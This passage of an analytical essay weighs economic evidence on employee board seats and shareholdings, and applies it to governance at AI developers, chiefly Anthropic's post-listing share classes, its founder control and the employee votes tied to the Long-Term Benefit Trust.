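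One of their explanations is that the laws give employees very little authority. Employees with a third of the seats can't carry a vote, and in Germany, even when they hold half, the chair's casting vote can break a tie against them. If this explanation is right, the research doesn't show what would happen under Ferreras's proposal, in which a chamber elected by employees could veto major decisions.

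They also point out that companies in these countries listen to employees anyway, which limits what a law can add. In a European survey that Harju and colleagues analysed, 80% of managers at companies with formal employee representatives reported consulting employees, as did 64% at companies without them. Finally, unions and pay agreements already settle many of the questions that employee directors might otherwise raise.

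The small effects are strong evidence against the more alarming predictions. Companies with minority employee representation didn't stop investing, lose profits or fail more often, and Finnish companies didn't keep their staff below 150 to escape the law, as they probably would have if it had cost them much. This seems to weaken Jensen and Meckling's argument that employee directors must be harmful because companies rarely offer employees seats. The fears are still reasonable for boards on which employees have a majority or a veto, because hardly any of the evidence covers such boards.

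The evidence also weakens the hopes for employee directors. If boards without them were making many expensive mistakes for lack of information, adding them should have raised profits noticeably, and it didn't. Perhaps the directors learned little, or learned things that didn't affect profits. The Finnish productivity gain is some evidence that information helps, but most representatives in that system had no vote. That supports the view that employees need information rights more than votes, although a comparison with Finnish representatives who could vote would be much better evidence.

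### An AI developer with a few thousand staff

None of these studies could detect whether employee directors prevent rare disasters. The larger Finnish companies contributed fewer than 2,000 company-years of data. If employee representatives prevented one catastrophe in every 1,000 company-years, that would mean at most two catastrophes, and a study of average wages and productivity would miss both. A finding that employee directors make little difference in most years is therefore almost irrelevant to whether they would matter in a crisis. At an AI developer, preventing a single disaster might more than justify the seat.

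The studies also measure effects on the company and its staff, whereas a cyberattack carried out with an AI model would mostly harm other people. Volkswagen harmed outsiders by selling diesel cars with software that reduced pollution only during official tests. It had sold about 11 million of them over several years when American regulators exposed the software in 2015. Half of Volkswagen's supervisory board came from the employee side, and some of its engineers knew about the software, but that knowledge doesn't seem to have reached the board in time to stop it. The case is evidence that having employee directors doesn't guarantee that a board will learn what employees know about a danger to the public, though one case can't show that such directors never help.

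Volkswagen had hundreds of thousands of employees. An employee director should find it easier to know the staff of an AI developer with 3,000, and could plausibly have met most of the people who run its safety tests. Whether the director hears about a bad result would depend on those people's trust, which no law or size threshold can guarantee.

AI researchers can also find new jobs more easily than Finnish factory workers could in 1992. Greater job security, the best supported benefit in the Finnish study, matters much less to an engineer with an offer from a rival at 95% of their current pay. Mobility might also make the chief executive more secretive. California courts refuse to enforce most promises not to work for a competitor, so an employee director could read the company's plans for its next model and start work at a rival days later. The director would still have to keep the plans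 secret, but a chief executive might not want to rely on that. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive tells the board less the more he fears what it will do with his information.

This is a reason to separate a board's work on safety from its work on strategy. An employee director who sat only on a safety committee, and saw test results but not product plans, would have few commercial secrets to take to a rival, and the chief executive could still discuss those plans with the rest of the board. But the director might not learn of a planned release until managers had already promised it to customers.

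Harju and colleagues mention that employee representation could have larger effects in the United States than in Europe, because American employees have fewer formal ways to be heard and want more of them. But staff at AI developers already argue with their executives in internal chats and open letters, which resembles the informal consultation that Jäger and colleagues think leaves European laws with little to add. At OpenAI in 2023, though, the staff talked a lot among themselves and the board knew very little about it.

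Economists have had to guess how much employee directors inform a board, but an AI developer could measure it. Before each release, someone independent could list every serious test result and check how many reached the directors, and how many days before the vote. If 2 of 12 serious results reached them in the year before an employee joined the board and 9 of 12 did in the year after, the employee director would very probably be informing the board. If the number rose but the chief executive began to bring plans to the board only after settling them, the directors would have learned more about test results but less about plans still being formed.

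## Whether employee votes restrain managers or protect them

An employee director who tells the board everything may still vote to keep a chief executive who should be replaced. In one economic theory, employees protect managers who pay them well, while in another they restrain chief executives who put their own interests first.

### Buying support with other people's money

*Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (Pagano and Volpin, 2005) argues that a manager who owns few shares can offer staff high pay and undemanding work, because the other shareholders bear most of the cost. He can then rely on the staff's support when someone tries to replace him.

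In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, the manager owns 5% of the shares. Each employee would need $10,000 a year to make up for the effort of working hard. Those caught slacking have to take another job at the market wage, so employees work hard only if the pay they would lose, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is at least $10,000. Close supervision catches half the slackers, so the company must pay $20,000 above the market wage. Light supervision catches a fifth, so the company must pay $50,000 above it. Light supervision therefore adds $30 million a year to payroll.

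The manager's 5% share of that $30 million cost is $1.5 million. Close supervision would make him unpopular and force him to fire people, and he would give up $2 million to avoid it. So he supervises lightly and comes out $500,000 ahead, while the other shareholders lose $28.5 million. If he owned 7% of the company, light supervision would cost him $2.1 million, so he would supervise closely.

A new owner with half the shares would bear $15 million of the cost, so it would cut pay. But existing shareholders won't sell for less than their shares will be worth after the cut, so a bidder profits only on shares it already owns. A bidder with 10% would gain $3 million, and might spend $1 million of that on lawyers and advisers. The manager can remove the remaining profit by giving contracts that a new owner can't change to two thirds of the staff. The saving then falls from $30 million to $10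 million, and the bidder's $1 million share only covers its fees.

Employee shares protect the manager even better. Suppose employees own 20% of the company and the takeover can't succeed without their shares. They would lose $30 million in pay and gain $6 million on their shares, so they would want another $24 million to sell. The bidder has at most $3 million to offer, so the manager keeps his job. Even if employees owned 55%, the takeover would leave them $13.5 million worse off.

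Under Delaware law, employees who own a little over 15% of a company can help its managers resist a takeover. Since 1987, a bidder who buys more than 15% without the board's approval has generally had to wait three years to complete a merger, unless it gets 85% of the shares or two thirds of the other shareholders agree. Employees can keep the bidder below 85% by refusing to sell. The camera maker Polaroid used an employee share plan this way against a bid from Shamrock Holdings, and many companies copied it.

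The theory also suggests that employees might prefer to keep the accountant's chief executive, despite his $50 million of secret contracts. If 1,000 employees together own 20% of the shares, the theft costs each of them $10,000. A new owner who stopped the theft but also cut their pay would cost each of them $30,000 a year.

Pagano and Volpin cite some evidence that managers behave like this. When American states made takeovers harder in the 1980s, pay at companies incorporated there rose 1 to 2% more than at others. A later study of individual plants found a rise of about 0.5% for blue-collar and 4% for white-collar workers. Managers who were safer from takeovers seem to have used some of their freedom to pay staff more, particularly those in offices, but this doesn't show that the staff helped protect them.

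### Holding back effort

In *The Internal Governance of Firms* (2010; journal version 2011), Acharya, Myers and Rajan asked why companies with weak boards and scattered shareholders survive. They imagined a chief executive who is about to retire, cares nothing for the company's future, and can pocket whatever he doesn't invest. Below him is a younger manager who expects to succeed him.

Suppose a company will bring in $100 million this year if its younger manager works hard and $60 million if she doesn't. She will work hard only if the chief executive leaves $25 million invested, so that the company is worth running when she takes over. Even a purely selfish chief executive will invest, because he can then take $75 million instead of $60 million.

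This works best when the company needs both the chief executive and his likely successor. If he does everything himself, he has no reason to care whether she makes an effort. If she does nearly everything, working hard now would do little to improve what she later gains from the top job.

In data on large American companies from 1992 onwards, the other top executives were on average four years younger than the chief executive, and almost 80% of new chief executives came from among them. These figures fit the assumption that subordinates usually have a future at the company to protect, but they don't show that subordinates restrain the chief executive.

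In Acharya and colleagues' theory, the younger manager can restrain the chief executive without a vote, simply by no longer trying. She doesn't organise anyone or go to the board. She doesn't argue either, because arguing is "probably an easy way to get fired". The theory therefore can't be used to argue for employee votes, although it does show that employees can restrain a chief executive.

The two theories disagree less than they seem to. Both assume that employees earn more at their company than they could elsewhere and want to keep doing so, so they resist a chief executive who is running the company down and help one who overpays them. The theories are harder to apply to a chief executive who does both, such as one who pays generously today with money the company will need in five years. Older employees might back him, while younger ones might not.

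### Half the board in Germany

German supervisory boards appoint managers and set their pay, so a manager may need employee votes. Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and The Firm*, found that companies whose employees held half the seats traded at a 31% discount to companies whose employees held a third. The companies with half also had more people on the payroll, and their managers' pay gave them incentives that did not serve shareholders well. Shareholders responded by having the company borrow more, which commits cash to lenders before anyone else can claim it, and by linking supervisory directors' pay to the company's performance.

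The study started from the 250 largest listed companies outside finance and used 902 yearly observations from 1989 to 1993. Its main difficulty is that German law sets the employees' share of seats by headcount, so the companies where employees held half the seats were also the larger ones. Gorton and Schmid's 2002 draft, which put the discount at 26%, allowed for almost any form of size effect before measuring the effect of board seats. The discount remained in each of the five years.

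The period was also unusual because Germany's reunification in 1990 made cheap labour available in the east and gave western employees a strong reason to fight layoffs.

The longer payrolls look like the bargain in Pagano and Volpin's theory, with jobs in place of high pay. But employees might have protected those jobs against the managers' wishes. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether managers kept their own jobs longer after bad results at companies where employees held half the board seats, which the study's main findings don't cover. Cause and effect are also uncertain. NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, a 2026 overview, describes credible causal evidence on German codetermination as "elusive" before researchers began comparing companies on either side of the 1994 reform. That more credible comparison covers only companies where employees hold a third of the board seats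 or none, and it found no such damage.

### Saving jobs by selling assets

*Labor and Corporate Governance* (Atanassov and Kim, 2009) compared how poorly performing companies restructured in different countries. Where the law gave unions a strong position and investors a weak one, these companies tended to sell assets to avoid large layoffs, and in return workers helped protect the underperforming managers.

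Asset sales led to still worse performance in countries with weak investor protection, but in countries with strong protection they improved performance and came with more layoffs. Atanassov and Kim report that heavy debt also made union laws less effective at preventing layoffs, presumably because lenders insist on payment regardless of what staff and managers have agreed.

This is the closest the research comes to showing that employees and managers protect each other. But countries differ in many ways besides their union and investor laws, and strong legal rights for unions are not the same as board seats for employees. The result suggests that employee influence does most harm where nobody else can discipline managers. That could apply to several AI developers, where the other shareholders can't outvote the founders.

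### Shares in employees' hands

American employees get votes more often through shares than through board seats. *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck, 2006) compared listed companies where employees owned substantial stakes with other listed companies. The companies with substantial employee stakes invested less in long-term assets, took fewer risks, grew more slowly, created fewer jobs and were less productive. The sample was 225 companies where staff held at least 5%, with data from 1995 to 2001, according to *Public Company Study Says Employee Ownership Hurts Performance*, a summary by NCEO, an American nonprofit that studies employee ownership.

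Faleye and colleagues think employees vote to protect the combined value of their wages and shares, and that wages usually matter more. A project with an 80% chance of raising the share price by half and a 20% chance of ruining the company would gain shareholders 20% on average. Weighted by the same odds, an employee with $20,000 of shares and a job worth $100,000 more than the next best one would gain $8,000 from success and lose $24,000 from failure, and so should vote against the project.

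For the AI engineer with $1.5 million of shares and a rival's offer at 95% of current pay, the same project has an expected gain of $600,000 and an expected loss of $315,000, so this engineer should vote for it, like any other shareholder. The caution that Faleye and colleagues found probably doesn't extend to employees who own a lot of shares and can easily find work. Their votes would probably benefit the other shareholders but not slow a developer down.

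The study also can't rule out that companies gave employees shares because the companies were already in trouble, for example in exchange for a pay cut. Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, looked at why companies set up these plans and found that the effects depended on the plan's size. Plans with less than 5% of the shares benefited both employees and shareholders at companies with a moderate number of staff. The benefit was weaker at those with so many employees that nobody's work could move the share price. Plans above 5% had small effects on average, because companies often set them up to save cash by paying staff in shares, or to fend off a takeover. The paper's 2009 draft, *Employee Capitalism or Corporate Socialism?*, said more bluntly that managers "bribe" workers to win their support.

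*Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* found that where employees had substantial voting rights, managers were more entrenched and made acquisitions that destroyed value. Employees' support depended on managers treating them well.

These findings don't show that employee ownership is bad for companies in general. NCEO cites a review of 102 studies, covering 56,984 companies, that found a positive but tiny correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance. That would explain less than a fifth of 1% of the differences in performance between companies. Most of the gains seem to come from small holdings that give employees a reason to care about the share price, while the harm appears where employees own enough to decide who runs the company.

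### United Airlines after 1994

In July 1994, United Airlines' pilots, machinists and non-union staff accepted about $4.9 billion in lower pay and looser work rules over almost six years in return for 55% of the company. The flight attendants did not take part. Employees also got three of the twelve board seats, one each for the pilots' union, the machinists' union and the salaried staff.

The airline did well at first, with large profits in the mid-1990s and a share price that had more than doubled by 1997.

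Then the unions began to influence who ran the company. John Edwardson, the president and expected next chief executive, was known for being tough on costs. The pilots' and machinists' unions opposed him, and he left in 1998. James Goodwin, whom the unions found more acceptable, became chief executive in 1999.

The pay cuts ended in 2000, and the pilots wanted more than their old pay back. They refused to fly overtime that summer, and United cancelled thousands of flights. Goodwin agreed to immediate raises of more than 20%. The pilots' stake in the company was about a quarter at its peak, so they paid for perhaps a quarter of their own raise and other shareholders paid for the rest. Their vote on the board did not lead them to hold down their pay demands, because they gained much more from the raise than they lost as shareholders.

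In October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks sharply reduced air travel, United's chief executive, James Goodwin, wrote to employees that the airline would "perish" the next year if it kept losing money at its current rate. The unions demanded that he leave, and the board replaced him before the end of the month. United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, which left the remaining employee shares almost worthless.

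United fits the finding that employees' support for managers is conditional. The unions helped remove a cost-cutter before he could become chief executive, accepted a gentler successor, and dropped him when he turned to cutting costs. They held managers to account for how they treated staff, but the employee directors worked against shareholders who wanted the board to control pay.

United's bankruptcy may have had other causes. US Airways, which was not majority-owned by its employees, went bankrupt four months before United, and American Airlines avoided bankruptcy in 2003 only after deep pay cuts. New recruits and flight attendants at United got no share of the ownership deal, so much of the workforce never became owners. The case is a good example of how employee directors behave when pay is the main issue, but it is poor evidence about whether they cause a company to fail.

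### What staff at AI developers have opposed

Employees of AI developers have not had the board seats or the majority of shares that United's employees had, so the best guide to how they would vote is what they have signed and what they might have lost by signing it.

| Episode | Position on management | What employees stood to lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Against | Little money, possibly a job | Google let the contract lapse |
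| Altman's removal, OpenAI, 2023 | For the dismissed chief executive | The share sale and perhaps the company | Altman returned |
| Project Nimbus, Google, 2024 | Against | Their jobs | Google fired about 50 people |
| "Pacing the Frontier", several companies, 2026 | In agreement | Almost nothing | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against it, around a dozen resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew its contract. The contract was reportedly worth about $15 million at first, and the company's annual revenue was about $137 billion, so giving it up cost Google's employees very little as shareholders.

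Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices to protest against the contract, but Google kept it. The contrast with Maven suggests that protest works when the contract is small and the protesters are numerous. Both protests were sincere opposition to management, since the organisers had nothing to gain and some of those at the 2024 sit-ins lost their jobs.

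More than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 petition on slowing automated AI development. They addressed it to the US government and wanted the same limits for every company, so nobody had to ask their own employer to give anything up. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition.

The endorsement could count as a success for the staff, who may have made it easier for executives to say publicly what they already thought. But the letter provides almost no evidence that employees would vote against management, because signing it did not require them to oppose management. A better test would be a letter asking one developer to delay a profitable model while its rivals went ahead. No developer's staff has made a request on that scale.

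Pagano and Volpin's bargain depends on employees earning more than the market would pay them. AI researchers often don't, because rivals constantly bid for them, so a new chief executive couldn't cut their pay by much. They have less reason than a United pilot to protect a dishonest boss, since they can get the same salary under someone else. But they lose a great deal if the share price falls, so they will protect a chief executive they believe it depends on.

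The manager's side of the bargain also looks different. Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI in 2023, so generous pay for staff cost him nothing, but he was not seeking a quiet life. Pagano and Volpin mention that companies can also win allies with long-term commitments to environmental or charitable causes. An AI developer's safety commitments might work the same way. Staff who joined because of those commitments will defend a chief executive who seems to believe in them, whether or not he keeps them.

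On this evidence, most staff at an AI developer would probably vote with management on a large release but against management on a small contract they found distasteful. Their votes on the release would add little, because they would vote much as shareholders do. Shares that carry votes but no claim on profits, such as Anthropic's Class E shares, would not change this, because the people who hold them usually hold ordinary shares too.

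### The power to resign

Researchers may not need votes. *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay published by Brookings early in Donald Trump's second term, argues that the people who build AI, because there are so few of them, have more power than the people who run the companies. An expert told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make one of the best models, though the number has since grown. Star researchers could earn $5 million a year or more. He writes that executives privately agreed that their staff might be the most powerful workforce in modern history.

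An investor who talks to these researchers for a living may overrate them, and he admits their power has some limits. No single employee can stop a release. The leaders control the budgets, which run to hundreds of millions of dollars for training one model. When people have resigned because they couldn't change their company's direction, others have taken their place.

A threat to resign also has to involve enough people to change the company's decision. If losing a researcher costs a developer $10 million and a release is worth $200 million, the company will accept 15 resignations but give in to a threat of 25. Each researcher has to decide without knowing how many others will follow. If only 15 resign, each may give up $1.5 million of unvested shares without stopping the release. At OpenAI in 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire everyone removed most of that risk.

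Job mobility is a deeper problem for Acharya and colleagues' theory. They accept in a footnote that the restraint they describe breaks down when employees can be just as well rewarded for their expertise elsewhere, because those employees have no reason to care what the chief executive leaves behind. They suspect this happened in banking before the 2008 financial crisis, as employees became more mobile and put less pressure on their colleagues to think long term. The researchers whose departure would hurt an AI developer most therefore have the least self-interest in its future.

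Employees may have unselfish reasons for wanting a vote. Many AI researchers worry about the effects of AI on the world. Moving to a rival doesn't end that worry, and it takes the worried people out of the company. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about a decline in quality tend to leave first, which leaves fewer people to complain. OpenAI lost several of its most safety-minded researchers in 2021, when they left to found Anthropic, a company with a different structure.

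Resignation and voting also give power to different people. A developer may be desperate to keep a researcher who can improve its next model, but able to replace a safety tester within a month. Voting would give the two an equal say, but 60 safety staff among 3,000 employees would have only 2% of the votes. The testers might have more influence if they told the researchers what they had found, because the researchers can threaten to leave. They can do that only if the company lets people outside the safety team see the test results, so a right to information could make that threat much more useful.

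## Founder, public and employee shares at Anthropic and other developers

Researchers who think their company is making a mistake can threaten to leave, and its outside shareholders can sell. Williamson thought shareholders needed a stronger protection, a vote for the board, which can replace the managers. At several of the largest AI developers, outside shareholders have that vote, but the founders hold a majority of the votes and can always outvote them.

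### Who can outvote whom

Founders usually keep control through share classes with different voting rights. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares in its parent company, Alphabet, that carry ten votes each, while the public's shares carry one vote or none. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes through a similar arrangement, according to Webull. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power with him. Microsoft gives every share one vote and has no controlling shareholder.

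| Company | Who controls the general vote | Share of the votes | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | 50.1% from one special share, about 61% with their ordinary shares | About 10% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% | About 13% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | A little over 50% | About 12% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% before the listing | About 42% before the listing |
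| Microsoft | Nobody | Largest holder has under 10% | Under 10% |

Musk's current percentages are unconfirmed. The percentages in the table date from when SpaceX was private, and SpaceX's sale of shares to the public will have reduced at least his share of the stock.

Microsoft's history suggests that a small shareholder can gain influence when nobody controls a majority of the votes. In 2013 the investment firm ValueAct, which owned less than 1% of the company, pressed for changes. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced his retirement, and a week later ValueAct obtained the right to a board seat. The two events may have had separate causes, but the directors knew that the funds owning most of Microsoft could have voted for ValueAct's candidates.

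In 2019, about two thirds of the votes from outside shareholders at Facebook (now Meta) supported replacing Zuckerberg as chair with an independent director. The proposal failed because he voted against it. Shareholder activists also tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. A board elected by outside shareholders would have had more reason to listen, though it might have ignored the problem too.

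Founder control hasn't obviously hurt investors in newly listed companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter on American listings since 1980. Technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors probably accept weaker voting rights only in the most promising companies, so the share structure may not have caused the difference.

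Three years is also a short time. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in "The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation" that dual-class companies start out worth more than similar single-class companies and lose the advantage as they age. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in "Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies" (2009) that companies paid their chief executives more and made worse acquisitions when the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the stock was wider.

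The Anthropic founders' share of the votes is already much larger than their share of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would widen the gap. If they all do, they will together own about 2% of the company and still hold about 52% of the votes.

### Five kinds of share at Anthropic

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. The offering covered 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale to seven technology companies closed at the same time and brought the total to nearly $120 billion, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of stock.

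| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | Never |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No | No expiry date |
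| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No | After fewer than three founders remain |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No | When Class F does |

The founder share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the filing's seven drafts, notes that the first draft had no such share and left control with the Trust.

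Class N keeps Anthropic's largest business partners out of the general vote. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, which would have made them a powerful voting block. They do have other protection, since companies that supply Anthropic with chips and computing power have contracts that determine when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that this doesn't show that any supplier has used its contract to pressure Anthropic. Still, the contracts fit Williamson's expectation that suppliers can bargain for their own terms, and Microsoft gained considerable influence over OpenAI in 2023 without a vote.

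The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Trust elects the other four, but one of them also needs the agreement of the board's nominating committee, which includes co-founder Daniela Amodei. KSL explains that Nasdaq allows her to sit on it because the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. So the Trust can fill three seats alone, the founders can fill three, and the seventh probably needs the consent of both.

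### If every other shareholder votes no

If the founders backed a proposal and every Class A share, including their own, were voted against it, the founders would still win by about 30 million votes. There are about 7.5 billion Class A shares with one vote each, and the Class F share's weight adjusts to stay at 50.1% of the total, which here is about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share's weight would grow to about 8.53 billion votes, and the founders would still win.

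Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds Class A shares that carry about 1.6% of all votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, these shares add about 11 percentage points to the founders' combined vote. The founders would therefore win by about 61% to 39% even if every other shareholder opposed them.

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can direct the 50.1%, because each has one vote inside Founder LLC. If the other three voted their own Class A shares against the proposal and every outside investor also opposed it, the four would still win by 56.5% to 43.5%.

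Donors can sometimes keep the voting rights to shares they give to charity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds irrevocable rights to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for charity), far fewer than the 237 million shares of his own that he has kept.

### If the founders can't agree

Seven founders voting yes or no can't tie unless someone abstains, but if one leaves, the remaining six could split three to three. In a tie, the Class F votes are generally cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided enough holders take part, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If 70% of the Class A votes oppose a proposal, so do 70% of the Class F votes, and the final result is 70 to 30 against.

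The founders on the two sides own about the same number of Class A shares, so their votes would roughly cancel out and outside investors would decide the outcome.

This rule could matter for safety, even though shareholders don't vote on individual releases. Suppose four founders want to elect a director who favours delaying powerful models, and three want one who favours quicker releases. The four win if they all vote, but if one of the four abstains, the choice passes to investors, who would probably prefer the second candidate. The cautious founders therefore have more to lose from a deadlock, which gives the other three some bargaining power.

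The arrangement has no time limit. It starts to wind down once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Founders drop out if they die, quit, sell too many shares or lose their membership for "cause". The company takes back the Class F share without payment 450 days later, so outside shareholders would wait almost 18 months after most of the founders had gone. They would then choose only the directors whom the Trust doesn't. According to KSL, the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of their directors each year.

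### Votes for employees

Anthropic planned to create Class E shares once its listing was complete. Holders would receive no dividends, and nothing if the company were sold.

After reading the full filing, thezvi reported that Class E voting power is "almost entirely proportional to shares pledged to charity by employees", instead of following the usual rule of one vote per share or per person. For example, an engineer who owns 18,000 ordinary shares, worth about $1.5 million at the offering price, and has pledged half of them would have about 9,000 votes, while a sales manager who owns 100,000 shares and has pledged none would have almost no votes.

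This could give a small group most of the votes, because people who joined when Anthropic was small received far more shares. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If 50 early employees had each pledged 2 million shares, 1,000 later ones had pledged 20,000 each, and the remaining 4,250 had pledged 1,000 each, the 50 would hold about 80% of the votes. This breakdown is invented, but any rule based on pledged shares will favour early staff who have pledged a lot.

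The pledge does weaken one objection to employee votes, that staff with a lot of shares will want every model released. Take the safety director who owned $4 million of shares and would lose $200,000 from a delay that cut their value by 5%. If the director had pledged 80% of the shares, the delay would cost the director $40,000 and the charities $160,000. A 1% chance of an accident that halved the company's value would cost the director $4,000 on average. The delay would still cost the director ten times as much as the accident risk, but a well-paid person can more easily follow their conscience when $40,000 is at stake rather than $200,000. But someone who has promised the money to a cause they care about may mind the charity's loss as much as their own.

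### How the Trust can lose

The most important matter on which employees' votes seem to count is the Trust itself. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the Trust with employees' support. If this mechanism has replaced the failsafe that Anthropic described in 2023, investors can no longer abolish the Trust, but the founders and employees together can.

It is unconfirmed how many votes it takes to overrule the Trust, and whether the founders and employees must each approve or have their votes counted together. It is also unclear whether "overrule" means reversing a single choice, such as the removal of a director, or permanently changing the Trust's powers, and whether Class E covers anything else.

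Employees' power over the Trust depends on how the votes are counted. If each group has to approve a change, employees have a veto, and the founders can't change the Trust unless holders of most of the pledged shares agree. If the votes go into one pool and the founders start with just over half, they don't need the employees' votes. Thezvi's account suggests that the founders need the employees, which fits the first reading better.

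Suppose the Trust's directors vote to delay a model because of the engineer's cyberattack result, and the founders think the delay will ruin the company. The founders could ask employees to help overrule the Trust, but they would need most of the votes, so the delay would stand if the employees refused. The founders could also use this power against future trustees who wanted to release a model too soon. That is conceivable because none of the current trustees is an AI safety researcher, whereas several of the founders have spent much of their careers on the subject.

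OpenAI's staff and chief executive did something similar in 2023, when employees threatened to move to Microsoft. A formal vote would settle such a dispute more calmly, because nobody would need to make that kind of threat. It would also make it easier for a chief executive to defeat the trustees, because he could do so without the company coming close to collapse.

### A check on the founders, or more power for them

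Giving employees a veto restrains the founders if the alternative is letting them overrule the Trust alone. Before the listing, however, overruling the Trust took a large supermajority of shareholders, and the founders' own stakes were far too small to provide it. The founders probably gain from the change, because they now need votes from staff whom they hire, promote and pay, rather than from investors whom they would have had to persuade.

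The expiry date supports the same conclusion. Class E disappears when Class F does, so employees lose their votes when the founders lose theirs. This fits an override that needs both groups, which has no use for Class E once Class F is gone. If Anthropic had wanted to give employees a lasting say in how it is run, it would have had no obvious reason to tie that say to the founders' control.

Weighting votes by charitable pledges may make the electorate even friendlier to the founders. The people with the most votes will tend to be early employees who have given away much of their wealth, as the founders have promised to do. Many have probably worked with the founders for years and trust them. But they could also be unusually hard to persuade if they thought the founders were abandoning the company's mission. An employee who joined in 2021 to make AI safer and pledged half their shares is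 better suited to protecting the Trust than a newly hired salesperson.

Past behaviour at AI developers suggests that employees would usually support the founders, as OpenAI's staff supported Altman. Anthropic's Trust would at least have time to make its case, whereas OpenAI's directors acted first and explained almost nothing. The trustees may have no way to address the staff except through channels that managers run.

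Employees who resign may also lose their votes. The filing's cover says that Anthropic will issue Class E shares to employees, but not what happens to those shares when an employee leaves. If they lapse, the researchers who object most strongly and resign will be missing from the vote, and those who stay will be more inclined to back the founders.

### Why Anthropic wants this, and why investors might not

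The filing calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", while The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people who said extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so the founders would have been exposed to that pressure without the extra votes.

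Anthropic offers evidence that its leaders will give up money. The Straits Times quotes the filing's claim that the company chose not to develop "commercially attractive" image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Anthropic also gave only selected customers access to Mythos Preview, a model that was particularly good at cybersecurity. The first example is weak, because a company short of computing power might drop a side product for ordinary business reasons. Limiting access to Mythos Preview is better evidence that the founders will give up money to protect outsiders. Still, Anthropic made both decisions before it had public shareholders, so they don't show that it needed a founder share.

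Anthropic also had other defences. Its directors may lawfully put the public ahead of profit, and a merger needs the board's approval, so the Trust's directors could refuse an unwelcome one. The founder share adds control over the seats that the Trust doesn't fill and over other general votes. Without it, an investor who bought most of the Class A shares could have elected three directors and lobbied the company from inside. The share also protects the founders' position if they fall out with the Trust, which is harder to justify as a service to humanity.

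Anthropic's IPO filing warns buyers that they generally won't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote", Lichtenberg reports. According to The Straits Times, the company's leaders may take decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure makes it harder to take over the company or remove directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, thinks the design could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but worries that a small group's judgment will shape the product for years.

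Many people bought the shares anyway, and the price closed at $88.91 on 20 November, 7% above the offering price. Buyers knew the terms in advance, which is fairer than changing the rules for existing shareholders, as critics accuse other companies' founders of doing. The Legal 500 notes that the founders of the internet company Cloudflare are in a Delaware court for trying to increase their control seven years after the company listed, and that shareholders have sued over a plan to preserve Zuckerberg's control of Meta.

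### How each side would judge it

Williamson thought shareholders should vote because they have no other protection, and that information was enough for employees. Anthropic has nearly reversed this. Its public shareholders' votes can't decide the outcome, and its employees have votes but, on the available evidence, no new right to information. Employees might be asked to overrule the Trust over the engineer's test result without having seen it.

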